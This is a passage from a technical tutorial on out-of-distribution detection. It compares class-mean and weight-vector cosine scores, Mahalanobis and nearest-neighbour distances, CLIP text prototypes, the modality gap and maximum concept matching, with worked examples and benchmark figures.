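| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 (75.08) | 75.01 (74.69) | 89.11 (71.66) |

Dropping the vector lengths helped one network and hurt the other. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's weights with class means, especially for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where this raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images from 75.01% to 89.11% but lowered classification accuracy from 74.69% to 71.66%.

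The way training sets the weights accounts for this. For a training picture with label $y$, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes $w_k$ by an amount proportional to

$$(\mathbb{1}[y = k] - p_k)\, z,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y = k]$ is 1 if the picture belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Over many steps, $w_k$ accumulates the embeddings of its own class minus those of the other classes. Pictures that the network already classifies with near certainty add almost nothing, because the bracket is close to zero. A weight vector therefore points towards whatever distinguishes its class from the rest. A class mean counts every picture of the class and keeps what the classes have in common.

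Suppose every beagle picture has the embedding (4, 3) and every husky picture has the embedding (3, 4). If both weights start at zero, training moves the beagle weight along (1, −1) and the husky weight along (−1, 1). Suppose also that an OOD picture has the embedding (5, 0).

| Picture | Largest cosine with a class mean | Largest cosine with a weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
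| OOD picture (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The weights give the OOD picture a far higher score than any real beagle. The features that the two breeds share lie along (1, 1), a direction that helps to tell a dog from something else. The weights have no component in that direction because it doesn't help to tell a beagle from a husky.

### Neural collapse

Class means and weight vectors align under neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues long after the network has learned to classify its training pictures, the embeddings of each class shrink toward a single point. The centred means, which are the class means minus the average of all embeddings, approach equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. Each weight vector becomes parallel to its class's centred mean, a property known as self-duality, and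 the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

If $w_k$ were a positive multiple of $\mu_k$, the two scores would be identical, because the cosine ignores length. But self-duality concerns centred means, and CTM does not centre. The beagles and huskies above have collapsed completely, and their centred means, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), are parallel to the weights. The cosine between the beagle weight and the raw beagle mean is still only 0.14. More generally, under full collapse, if the raw means have equal lengths and a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, then

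$$\cos(\mu_k, w_k) = \sqrt{(1-\rho)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)}.$$

With 100 classes, this is 0.995 if the raw means are at right angles to each other and 0.70 if $\rho = 0.5$. So collapse makes the two versions agree only when the raw means are well spread out. The 14-point gap for the DenseNet suggests this network was not close to that state.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured self-duality directly in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They scaled the matrix of weights and the matrix of centred means each to a norm of 1 and took the squared distance between them, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine. The distance was 0.03 to 0.13 (a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98) in convolutional VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, and 0.85 to 1.27 (a cosine of 0.37 to 0.57) in vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained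 weights. Means and weights are therefore quite different prototypes in the fine-tuned transformers, even after centring.

### The influence argument

*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also offers a theoretical reason for using the cosine. It starts from the idea that two inputs are similar, as far as a network is concerned, if a small change to the weights affects the network's output on both in the same way. For an output $g$ and last-layer weights $W$, the influence kernel measures this as the cosine between two gradients:

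$$K_g(z', z) = \frac{\langle \nabla_W\, g(z'),\, \nabla_W\, g(z)\rangle}{\|\nabla_W\, g(z')\|\,\|\nabla_W\, g(z)\|}.$$

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Let $g$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$, to the network's probabilities $p$. It is zero when the network is completely undecided.
2. The gradient of $g$ with respect to $W$ is the matrix $(p - u)\,z^\top$.
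3. The inner product of two such matrices is the product of two ordinary inner products, so the kernel splits into two factors: $K_g(z', z) = \cos(p' - u,\; p - u)\cdot\cos(z', z)$.
4. Take $z' = \mu_k$, the mean of the class that the network predicts for $z$. The network gives this mean a probability close to 1 for class $k$, and the kernel becomes

$$K_g(\mu_k, z) = \frac{p_k - 1/K}{\sqrt{1 - 1/K}\,\sqrt{\|p\|^2 - 1/K}}\,\cos(\mu_k, z).$$

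5. The fraction is positive. A smaller cosine therefore goes with less influence, which the argument takes as a sign of an OOD input.

The last step holds only if the fraction is constant, but it varies between pictures. With three classes, an ambiguous beagle might have probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a cosine of 0.9 with its class mean, while a sofa has probabilities (1, 0, 0) and a cosine of 0.6. The fraction is 0.5 for the beagle and 1 for the sofa, so the kernel is 0.45 for the beagle and 0.60 for the sofa. The kernel therefore reverses the correct ranking given by the cosine. If influence were the right measure of familiarity, the detector should threshold the whole product, but CTM thresholds only the cosine.

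A different choice of $g$ does single out the cosine. If $g$ is the logit of class $k$, its gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $z$, and the kernel is exactly $\cos(z', z)$. However, this result follows from the last layer being linear and holds whatever angles OOD images make with the class means. Experiments are needed to determine whether those angles are wide.

### Euclidean, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances

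Several older detectors also compare an embedding with stored training embeddings but use a distance, so a low value means ID. The simplest is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, $\min_k \|z - \mu_k\|$. It depends on length, as its square shows:

$$\|z - \mu_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|\mu_k\|^2 - 2\,\|z\|\,\|\mu_k\|\cos(\mu_k, z).$$

If $z$ and $\mu_k$ both have length one, the squared Euclidean distance between them is $2 - 2\cos(\mu_k, z)$. Wang and Xiao note that distance and cosine similarity then rank all pictures identically.

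In symbols, the distance that the Mahalanobis detector of the previous section measures is

$$D_k(z)^2 = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu_{y_i})(z_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes, averaged over all $N$ training pictures, and the detector takes the smallest $D_k(z)$ as its score. Relative Mahalanobis distance instead uses $\min_k\,(D_k(z)^2 - D_0(z)^2)$, where $D_0(z)$ is the same distance computed with one mean and one covariance for the whole training set. When $z$ deviates in a direction along which pictures of every kind vary, both terms increase and the increases largely cancel.

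KNN normalises all embeddings to length one and scores a new input by the distance from its embedding to the $n$-th nearest training embedding. It needs no class labels and assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but it must store every training embedding. For ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, these take about 10 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the storage required for the class means.

To compare the distances, suppose the only class is beagle, with training embeddings (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5). The mean is (4, 0), and the variance is 1 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding $(z_1, z_2)$ to the mean is therefore $D^2 = (z_1 - 4)^2 + 4z_2^2$. KNN uses the single nearest neighbour.

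| Picture | Embedding | Cosine | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear beagle | (7, 0) | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Wolf | (4, 2) | 0.89 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| Sofa | (12, 0) | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.10 |

The Euclidean distance puts the wolf closer to the class than the beagle, because the beagle's embedding is unusually long. The cosine and KNN place the wolf furthest away but don't separate the sofa from the beagle, because those two embeddings point in the same direction. Only the Mahalanobis distance ranks the beagle as the closest of the three to the class.

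On real networks the Mahalanobis distance has been less reliable than this suggests. In the CTM tests on ImageNet-1k its average AUROC was 55.47%, barely better than chance. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) normalises embeddings to length one before computing the means and the covariance, which in the example would move the beagle and the sofa to the same point. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, this fixes much of the problem on ImageNet. In their comparison, the normalised version beat the original in 93% of cases on VGG-13 networks and 61% on fine-tuned transformers. It was seldom among the best detectors for CIFAR-sized images, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other, compared with 6% for the original. So the advantage of class-mean cosine over Mahalanobis in the 2023 table comes at least partly from normalisation.

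Class means can also detect OOD pictures without a distance threshold. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) classified camera-trap photographs of buffalo, elephants, lions, leopards and rhinos. Six other species, such as cheetahs and wildebeest, were OOD. They accepted a photograph when the classifier's prediction matched the species with the nearest class mean by Euclidean distance. With embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet, this yes-or-no test had an AUROC of 69.3%, compared with 75.1% for energy. A graded score for the agreement reached 80.1%.

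### Classes with several clusters

A single mean represents a class well only if the class forms one cluster. Suppose half the photographs of beagles are close-ups of faces with the embedding (1, 0), and half show the whole dog and have the embedding (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and every beagle has a cosine of 0.71 with it. An OOD picture at (1, 1) has a cosine of 1, so no threshold can accept the beagles and reject the OOD picture. KNN can separate them because each beagle has the same embedding as its nearest neighbours, while the OOD picture is 0.77 from the nearest beagle after embeddings are scaled to unit length. Using two prototypes for the class would also solve the problem.

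Inputs from the same class can look very different, particularly where a detector works on parts of a picture. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) points out that a pixel labelled "car" may show a windshield, a door or a tyre.

For whole-picture classifiers, the available evidence suggests that using one mean per class, rather than several cluster centres, loses little accuracy in OOD detection. Wang and Xiao tested this indirectly with five random training pictures per class on ImageNet-1k, using the varied photographs of OpenImage-O as OOD. Measuring similarity to each picture separately and averaging the results gave an AUROC of 87.06%. Averaging the five pictures into one mean first gave 90.24%, and a mean of twelve pictures gave 91.19%. This shows that averaging removes noise from individual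 pictures, but a detector that used the nearest of several cluster centres might still do better than one mean. Cross-entropy training also makes separate clusters within a class less likely, since it pulls each class together. This doesn't apply to an encoder such as CLIP, which never trained on the task's classes.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Wang and Xiao reran CTM alongside many other detectors on the standard sets of OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that divides OOD images into near and far. The table gives AUROC in per cent. They did not run KNN on ImageNet-1k.

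| ID set | OOD | MSP | Energy | Relative Mahalanobis | KNN | CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03 | 87.58 | 86.20 | 90.64 | 89.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73 | 91.21 | 91.30 | 92.96 | 91.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27 | 80.91 | 80.15 | 80.18 | 80.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76 | 79.77 | 82.92 | 82.40 | 82.62 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34 | 82.50 | 82.57 | 81.57 | 83.13 |
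| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13 | 90.86 | 88.06 | 93.16 | 93.89 |
| ImageNet-1k | near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 76.54 | – | 75.69 |
| ImageNet-1k | far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 86.95 | – | 95.20 |

CTM beats MSP on far-OOD pictures everywhere, including by 10 points on ImageNet-1k, but on near-OOD pictures it is better only on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD result on ImageNet-1k averages SSB-hard, where CTM does worse than MSP (68.53% against 72.09%), and NINCO, where it does better. For the dog app, class means should therefore help a good deal with sofas but perhaps not at all with wolves. CTM is no longer the strongest detector of its kind. Scale, which rescales the embedding before the last layer, reached 81.36% on near-OOD and 96.53% on far-OOD pictures for ImageNet-1k, though it did much worse than CTM on CIFAR-10.

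Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar dependence on distance in a larger comparison of 22 scores on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. They used three training methods for VGG-13 and four ID sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet). They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID pictures in CLIP's embedding space, and used rank tests to find the scores that were statistically tied for best. For VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit most often led on near-OOD pictures. CTM was among the best scores at mid distance, along with energy and a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and again on far-OOD pictures. On a separate group of ResNet-18 networks, CTM was the best of the single scores they tried using throughout.

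On the transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a few main directions of the training embeddings reconstruct a new embedding. This result is little evidence about class means, because the CTM formula in the appendix uses weight vectors instead, $\max_k \cos(w_k, z)$. The substitution may matter little for the VGG-13 networks, where the weights and centred means nearly coincide. In the transformers they are far apart, and real class means could have done better or worse than the weights. Across networks, the degree of neural collapse correlated with which scores did well (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70), and prototype-based scores did better when collapse was stronger. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that the link may not be causal.

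All of these tests take the embedding from the end of the network. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, build class means at several depths. At each chosen layer, they average the activations over the positions in the picture, normalise the result, average by class and normalise again. To score a new picture, they find its largest cosine to any class mean at each layer and average these values. Weighting the layers equally worked best, and using the last three stages of the network gave better results than the final embedding alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k.

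With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the fused score averaged 95.00% AUROC over five OOD sets, compared with 92.66% for the best competing method. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, the fused score had the lowest FPR95 in the comparison (43.02%), but LaREx had a higher AUROC (88.99% against 87.00%).

The extra layers may add little. Gul and colleagues did not include CTM among their baselines, and its FPR95 of 38.9% in the 2023 tests, on the same four OOD sets and the same network design, is lower than that of their fused score. Some of their baselines also look too weak. Energy's AUROC on ImageNet-1k, for example, is 50.30% in their table but 86.17% in the CTM tests. In the 2023 tests of single layers, class means taken one stage before the end did about as well as those from the final embedding on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 80.35% compared with 89.11%.

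The fused score also performs poorly on near-OOD images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 96.33% on house numbers, compared with 79.82% for MSP. On CIFAR-10, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-100 in style but belong to different classes, it reached only 67.57%, below MSP's 75.72%.

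## Class-name prompts as prototypes

Computing a class mean requires labelled images of the class, but a model such as CLIP can make a prototype from the class name alone.

### Building a text prototype

1. Put the name of class $k$ into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", which gives "A photo of a beagle."
2. Run this sentence through the text encoder and divide the resulting vector by its length.
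3. If there are several templates, repeat this for each one and average the vectors.
4. Divide the average by its own length. The result is the text prototype $t_k$.

The template helps because captions in CLIP's pretraining data are rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. They also adapted templates to the task, for example "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." The template embeddings are averaged once, in advance, so 80 templates take no more computation at test time than one. In CLIP-B/16, one of the smaller versions, an embedding has 512 numbers, and the prototypes of 1,000 classes take up about 2 megabytes.

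To add a breed to the dog app, the developer only has to type its name. Radford and colleagues counted how many labelled pictures per class a linear classifier needed, on the same embeddings, to match the zero-shot accuracy obtained from class names. It needed 16 on ImageNet, and the median over their datasets was 5.4. The number ranged from less than one, on Flowers102 (flower species) and EuroSAT (satellite images), to 184. So the method depends on how well the text encoder represents the class names.

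A class name can be as useful as several labelled pictures because it specifies which feature of a picture matters. A single photograph of a cat might also show a sofa, and nothing in the photograph indicates that the cat is the relevant part. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) used CLIP to sort pictures of dogs and cats. Accuracy was 84.2% with one labelled example of each, 99.7% with 16 of each, and 99.6% with only the two names.

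### When the name is wrong

ImageNet-1k has separate classes for the wading bird and the construction machine, but both are named "crane". Putting the same name in the same template gives both classes the same prototype, so every image has the same cosine similarity with both and the classifier has to break the tie arbitrarily. In *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023), a baseline prompt gave an accuracy of 0% on the machine and 46% on the bird, as one would expect if ties always went to the bird. Descriptions written for each sense raised accuracy to 76% on the machine and 78% on the bird. *NamedMask* (2022) took the simpler approach of renaming the classes "crane bird" and "tower crane". *ReCo* (2022) left out the classes with duplicate names.

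Duplicate prototypes don't change the largest cosine, which is 0.27 either way, although a softmax would split its probability between them. An ambiguous name is worse for detection when only one of its meanings is on the list. For example, suppose a birdwatching app has the class "crane", and its encoder uses a simplified space in which a perfect match has a cosine of 1. The encoder places "crane bird" at (1, 0), "tower crane" at (0, 1) and plain "crane" halfway between them.

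| Picture | Cosine with "crane" | Cosine with "crane bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Wading bird (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Construction crane (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.00 |

With the plain name, no threshold can accept the bird and reject the machine. The dog app has the same problem with "boxer", an example from Radford and colleagues, because the word can also mean an athlete. Their pet template is one way to specify the intended meaning.

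A name can also be too narrow, too broad or unusual. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined the quarter of ImageNet pictures for which CLIP ranked the right class among its top five but not first. CLIP can label pictures of the class "tusker" as "Asian elephant" because "tusker" doesn't contain the word "elephant", and it labeled screws as "metal nail". Such errors hurt classification more than detection, since the largest cosine for a screw that matches "metal nail" is still high and the detector accepts the picture. Detection suffers when the right name matches poorly and no other name on the list fits the picture.

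The choice of class name can greatly change accuracy. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, recognised 0% of the pictures in the class "sorrel" under that name and 98% under "common sorrel horse". In ImageNet, "sorrel" refers to a horse's colour, but the word more commonly means a plant. Accuracy on the class "canoe" reached 100% when the prompt used "kayak" instead, presumably because many of the pictures show kayaks. A class mean computed from those pictures would point towards kayaks regardless of the label, whereas a text prototype depends on the name in the prompt.

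### The largest cosine as a zero-shot detector

The simplest zero-shot detector is the one from the previous section with $t_k$ in place of the class mean:

$$S(x) = \max_k \cos(t_k, z).$$

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested this score with ImageNet-1k as ID. Their OOD pictures came from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, after they removed classes that overlapped with the ID classes. The test adapts to each model:

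1. For each OOD class, average the score that the model gives to 150 of its pictures. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
2. Sort the OOD classes by this average.
3. Pick eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from severity 0 (the easiest for this model) to severity 10 (the hardest).
4. Measure AUROC on each group, using 50 other pictures per class.

Galil and colleagues ran this on 525 classifiers trained for ImageNet-1k. The best CLIP model, whose image encoder is a large ResNet, had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models. Its lead came from the easier groups, and at severity 10, where all models were close to chance, it was below the median. They also compared three ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The CLIP version was ahead up to severity 6 and fell behind after that.

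They suspect, but did not test, that shared words cause the decline. For example, the monarch butterfly is an ImageNet-1k class and the viceroy butterfly is not. Viceroys look so much like monarchs that every model they studied labelled most viceroys as monarchs. An ordinary classifier is confused only by butterflies that look like monarchs, but the text "monarch butterfly" may match any picture of a butterfly fairly well because of the word "butterfly". If this explanation is right, the dog app could have trouble with wolves, since one of its breeds may well be the Irish wolfhound.

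The figure of 96% needs two qualifications. First, CLIP used the largest cosine while the other models used MSP, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the score. The strongest model, a vision transformer, improved by 10.6% when Galil and colleagues replaced MSP with the maximum logit. CLIP became mediocre when they added a softmax, a linear probe or both. Ming and colleagues found instead that a softmax helps, and the next section discusses this conflict. Second, Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1k objects in 38.2% of the pictures they sampled from this benchmark, which includes the class "orange tree" although "orange" is an ID class. Classes like this get high scores because their pictures can contain ID objects, so they are probably concentrated in the hardest groups. Part of the drop at high severity may therefore come from the benchmark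 rather than the detectors.

### Why a good match is still a small cosine

CLIP's image–text cosines mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and those for a right and a wrong name differ by a few hundredths. Ming and colleagues report cosines with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist plants as OOD. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures was about 0.26 (an angle of 75°). For the plants, the second-highest cosine was about 0.23 (77°), and the cosines with the other names were on average at most 0.03 lower. A plant that fits none of the hundred names is thus about equally similar to all of them.

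Ming and colleagues attribute this evenness to contrastive training, which spreads embeddings out. Evenly spread points in 512 dimensions are all about equally far apart. This explains only part of the evenness, because such points would have cosines close to 0, and the plants' cosines are around 0.2. The rest comes from where the images and texts lie as groups.

CLIP's image embeddings form one cluster and its text embeddings another. The modality gap is the offset between them, and its usual measure is the distance between the two averages:

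$$\Delta = \|\bar z - \bar t\|,$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the image embeddings and $\bar t$ the mean of the text embeddings, all scaled to length one beforehand. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a gap of 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. They also found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, so each cluster is narrow.

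These three numbers determine the typical cosine between a picture and an unrelated caption, provided that they describe the same embeddings. The average cosine between members of two sets is the dot product of the sets' means, so

$$\Delta^2 = \|\bar z\|^2 + \|\bar t\|^2 - 2\,\bar z \cdot \bar t, \qquad \bar z \cdot \bar t = \frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15.$$

A random picture and a random caption therefore have a cosine of about 0.15. The right caption's cosine isn't much higher because the training loss depends only on differences between cosines, and CLIP divides these by a temperature that ends up at 0.01. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 and the 32,767 others in the batch have 0.15 each. The right caption's softmax weight is then $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times that of each other caption, which gives it a probability of 99%. Raising its cosine to 0.9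 would hardly lower the loss further.

The gap between the clusters accounts for only part of the distance between a picture and its caption. If matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.30, their average squared distance is $2 - 2 \times 0.30 = 1.40$. The gap, with a length of 0.82, contributes $0.82^2 = 0.67$, or about half. The rest differs from pair to pair, and moving one cluster onto the other wouldn't remove it.

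A threshold chosen for class means therefore cannot be reused for text prototypes. Herzog and Wang show that cosines between two images run far higher than those between an image and a text, both in CLIP and in the similar models SigLIP and SigLIP2. Liang and colleagues' figures give an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.47} \approx 0.69$ between an image and the mean of all images. A detector that used class means with a threshold of 0.26 would accept practically everything, and one that used text prototypes with a threshold chosen for class means would reject every picture, even those of beagles. Adding a constant to every score changes neither AUROC nor FPR95, so the low values are not a defect in themselves. The designer just has to set the threshold with the prototypes that the detector will use.

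### Where the modality gap comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues point first to the random initial weights. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings is 0.99, so all images land in one narrow cone. Different random weights give a different cone, so CLIP's two encoders start in separate places. Training does not bring them together. When Liang and colleagues moved the trained clusters towards each other, the loss at CLIP's temperature went up.

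Two later papers explain why training leaves the gap between image and text embeddings open. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where images and texts start as two tight, separate clusters. The first training steps flatten each cluster along the line between them, until all images share one coordinate on this line and all texts share another. Once every image is matched to its own text, attraction and repulsion along the line cancel out, and training aligns the clusters only in the other directions. The loss can therefore get close to zero while the gap remains.

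Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, focus on the temperature, which CLIP learns along with its weights. In their model, the loss depends on the cosines multiplied by

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^2}{\tau},$$

where $\gamma$ is proportional to the offset between the clusters. Training can increase this factor by closing the gap or by lowering $\tau$, and lowering $\tau$ is faster. As a result, the gap shrinks no faster than $1/(\log t)^2$ with training time $t$. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only reduces it to a quarter. Yaras and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on 2,048 COCO pairs, and its gap followed this curve. They also show that mismatched pairs, which are common at the start, widen the gap early in training.

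Others hold that the gap would appear without any initial separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the causes that earlier work had proposed, found that a gap remained, and suggested the name "contrastive gap". In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders with the same design and starting weights on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings still moved 0.75 apart, while at 0.09 the distance was 0.07. Their explanation is that the loss penalizes wrong matches heavily at a low temperature, and a network that can't avoid all of them can reduce the penalty by narrowing the range of its cosines.

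*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists two further possible causes of the gap, too little training and captions that leave out much of what a picture shows. The digit experiment suggests that separate encoders and a low temperature are enough to produce the gap, even without incomplete captions or separate starting points. But that experiment used a tiny network, and several causes may combine in CLIP. Most of these explanations involve the temperature.

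Whether closing the gap is worthwhile is a separate question. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the standard loss and with xNCE, their variant that also treats some image–image and text–text pairs as wrong matches.

| Training loss | Gap | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learned temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5% |
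| xNCE, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 46.3% |

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model works, since a smaller gap went with slightly better accuracy in one case and much worse accuracy in another. The size also doesn't fully describe the separation between images and texts. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that the distance between centres ignores the shape of the clusters, and with 1% mixing a linear classifier could still distinguish images from texts 74% of the time.

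Moving the clusters together after training has also had mixed results. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), this steadily reduced the gap on ten datasets, but accuracy eventually fell. Chowers and colleagues kept accuracy constant by moving the texts only at right angles to the directions in which they differ from one another, and the predictions became less sensitive to noise. These benefits may not hold for OOD detection, because such a shift can change which of two pictures has the higher score even though it leaves each picture's nearest class name unchanged.

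### Wording and choice of model

Ming and colleagues tested prompt averaging with CLIP-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, using ImageNet-1k as ID and the softmax-scaled score defined in the next section. They averaged five templates: the standard one and four variants, which describe many objects of the class, a large one, a small one and a blurry photo. This lowered FPR95 over the usual four OOD sets from 38.17% to 35.23%, about two thirds of the improvement from moving from CLIP-B/16 to CLIP-L/14. The five templates did slightly better than the 80 that Radford and colleagues wrote for ImageNet, so adding templates stops helping detection fairly soon.

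A poor template can hurt performance more than a good one improves it. Chowers and colleagues report that changing the template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. In one example, CLIP recognised a dog when choosing between "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but chose the frog when the prompts began with "photograph of the". Changing the wording also moves every prototype, so the threshold has to be set again. Later methods learn the prompt from a few labelled pictures instead of relying on one written by hand.

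The image encoder's design seems to matter less, at least on average. Ming and colleagues compared CLIP-B/16, which uses a vision transformer, with a ResNet version of similar size and found average AUROCs of 90.77% and 89.97%, respectively. The difference was larger on iNaturalist's plant images, where FPR95 was 30.91% for the transformer and 44.51% for the ResNet.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) applied the same softmax-scaled score to many CLIP models. Among models pretrained on data from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at detection. The source of the data mattered more than its quantity. Further training on ImageNet-12K, which has about 12,000 classes, consistently improved detection, but some other fine-tuned models did worse than their zero-shot versions. There is much less evidence on image–text models other than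 CLIP. Miyai and colleagues found that OOD researchers rarely used them.

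## Maximum concept matching and the softmax temperature

The largest cosine between a picture and a text prototype does not reflect how well the picture matches the other class names. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, accounts for those matches by passing all the cosines through a softmax.

### The score

Let $s_k = \cos(t_k, z)$ be the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the text prototype of class $k$. The MCM score is

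$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a classifier whose logits are the cosines divided by $\tau$. Ming and colleagues use $\tau = 1$ unless they state otherwise.

The score lies between $1/K$ and 1. At $\tau = 1$ it stays close to $1/K$, because CLIP's cosines mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3. With 1,000 classes, a picture that has a cosine of 0.3 with one name and 0.1 with all the others scores only 0.00122. The score is therefore useless as a probability that the picture belongs to the class, but detection only requires the score to rank pictures. The threshold depends on $K$, so it has to be reset whenever someone adds a class.

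### A worked example

Suppose the dog app has five breeds and receives three pictures. One clearly shows a husky, one shows a wolf, and one shows a dog that could be a husky or a malamute. The two dogs are ID and the wolf is OOD. The pictures have the following cosines with the class names.

| Picture | Husky | Malamute | Beagle | Pug | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
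| Wolf | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Husky or malamute | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The wolf matches every name fairly well, whereas each dog matches some names much better than others.

| Score | Clear husky | Wolf | Husky or malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| MCM, $\tau = 1$ | 0.2165 | 0.2040 | 0.2170 |
| MCM, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.404 | 0.243 | 0.365 |
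| MCM, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.9998 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Ranking by the largest cosine puts the wolf first, so no threshold on it can accept the dogs and reject the wolf. MCM ranks both dogs above the wolf at temperatures of 1 and 0.1. At 0.01, CLIP's own temperature, the ambiguous dog falls below the wolf. The two swap ranks at about 0.0175.

### What the temperature changes

Taking the logarithm of $K$ times the score and multiplying by $\tau$ leaves the ranking of pictures unchanged and makes it easier to see what MCM computes. With $s_{(1)}$ for the largest cosine,

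$$\tau \log(K S_{\text{MCM}}) = s_{(1)} - \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big).$$

The last term is a kind of average of the $K$ cosines. At a high temperature $\tau$, it is close to their ordinary mean. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, it gives more weight to the highest cosines and approaches the largest one. MCM subtracts this average from the largest cosine.

For large $\tau$, expanding the exponentials gives

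$$\log(K S_{\text{MCM}}) \approx \frac{s_{(1)} - \bar s}{\tau} - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{2\tau^2},$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean of the $K$ cosines and $\text{Var}(s)$ their variance. The largest cosine minus the mean is 0.080 for the clear husky, 0.020 for the wolf and 0.084 for the ambiguous dog. The exact values of $\log(K S_{\text{MCM}})$ at $\tau = 1$ are 0.079, 0.020 and 0.082, so the first term alone is already a good approximation.

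A temperature is large here if it is much larger than the spread of the cosines. If a picture's cosines span at most 0.2, their variance is at most 0.01, and the variance term at $\tau = 1$ is at most 0.005, while the first term is usually around 0.1. Raising the temperature further shrinks all the scores towards $1/K$ but hardly changes their order. This is why MCM performs about equally well for any $\tau$ from 0.5 to 100, a result that Ming and colleagues report but do not explain. *GL-MCM* (2023), which adds a score for parts of the picture, also uses $\tau = 1$, chosen after trying several values.

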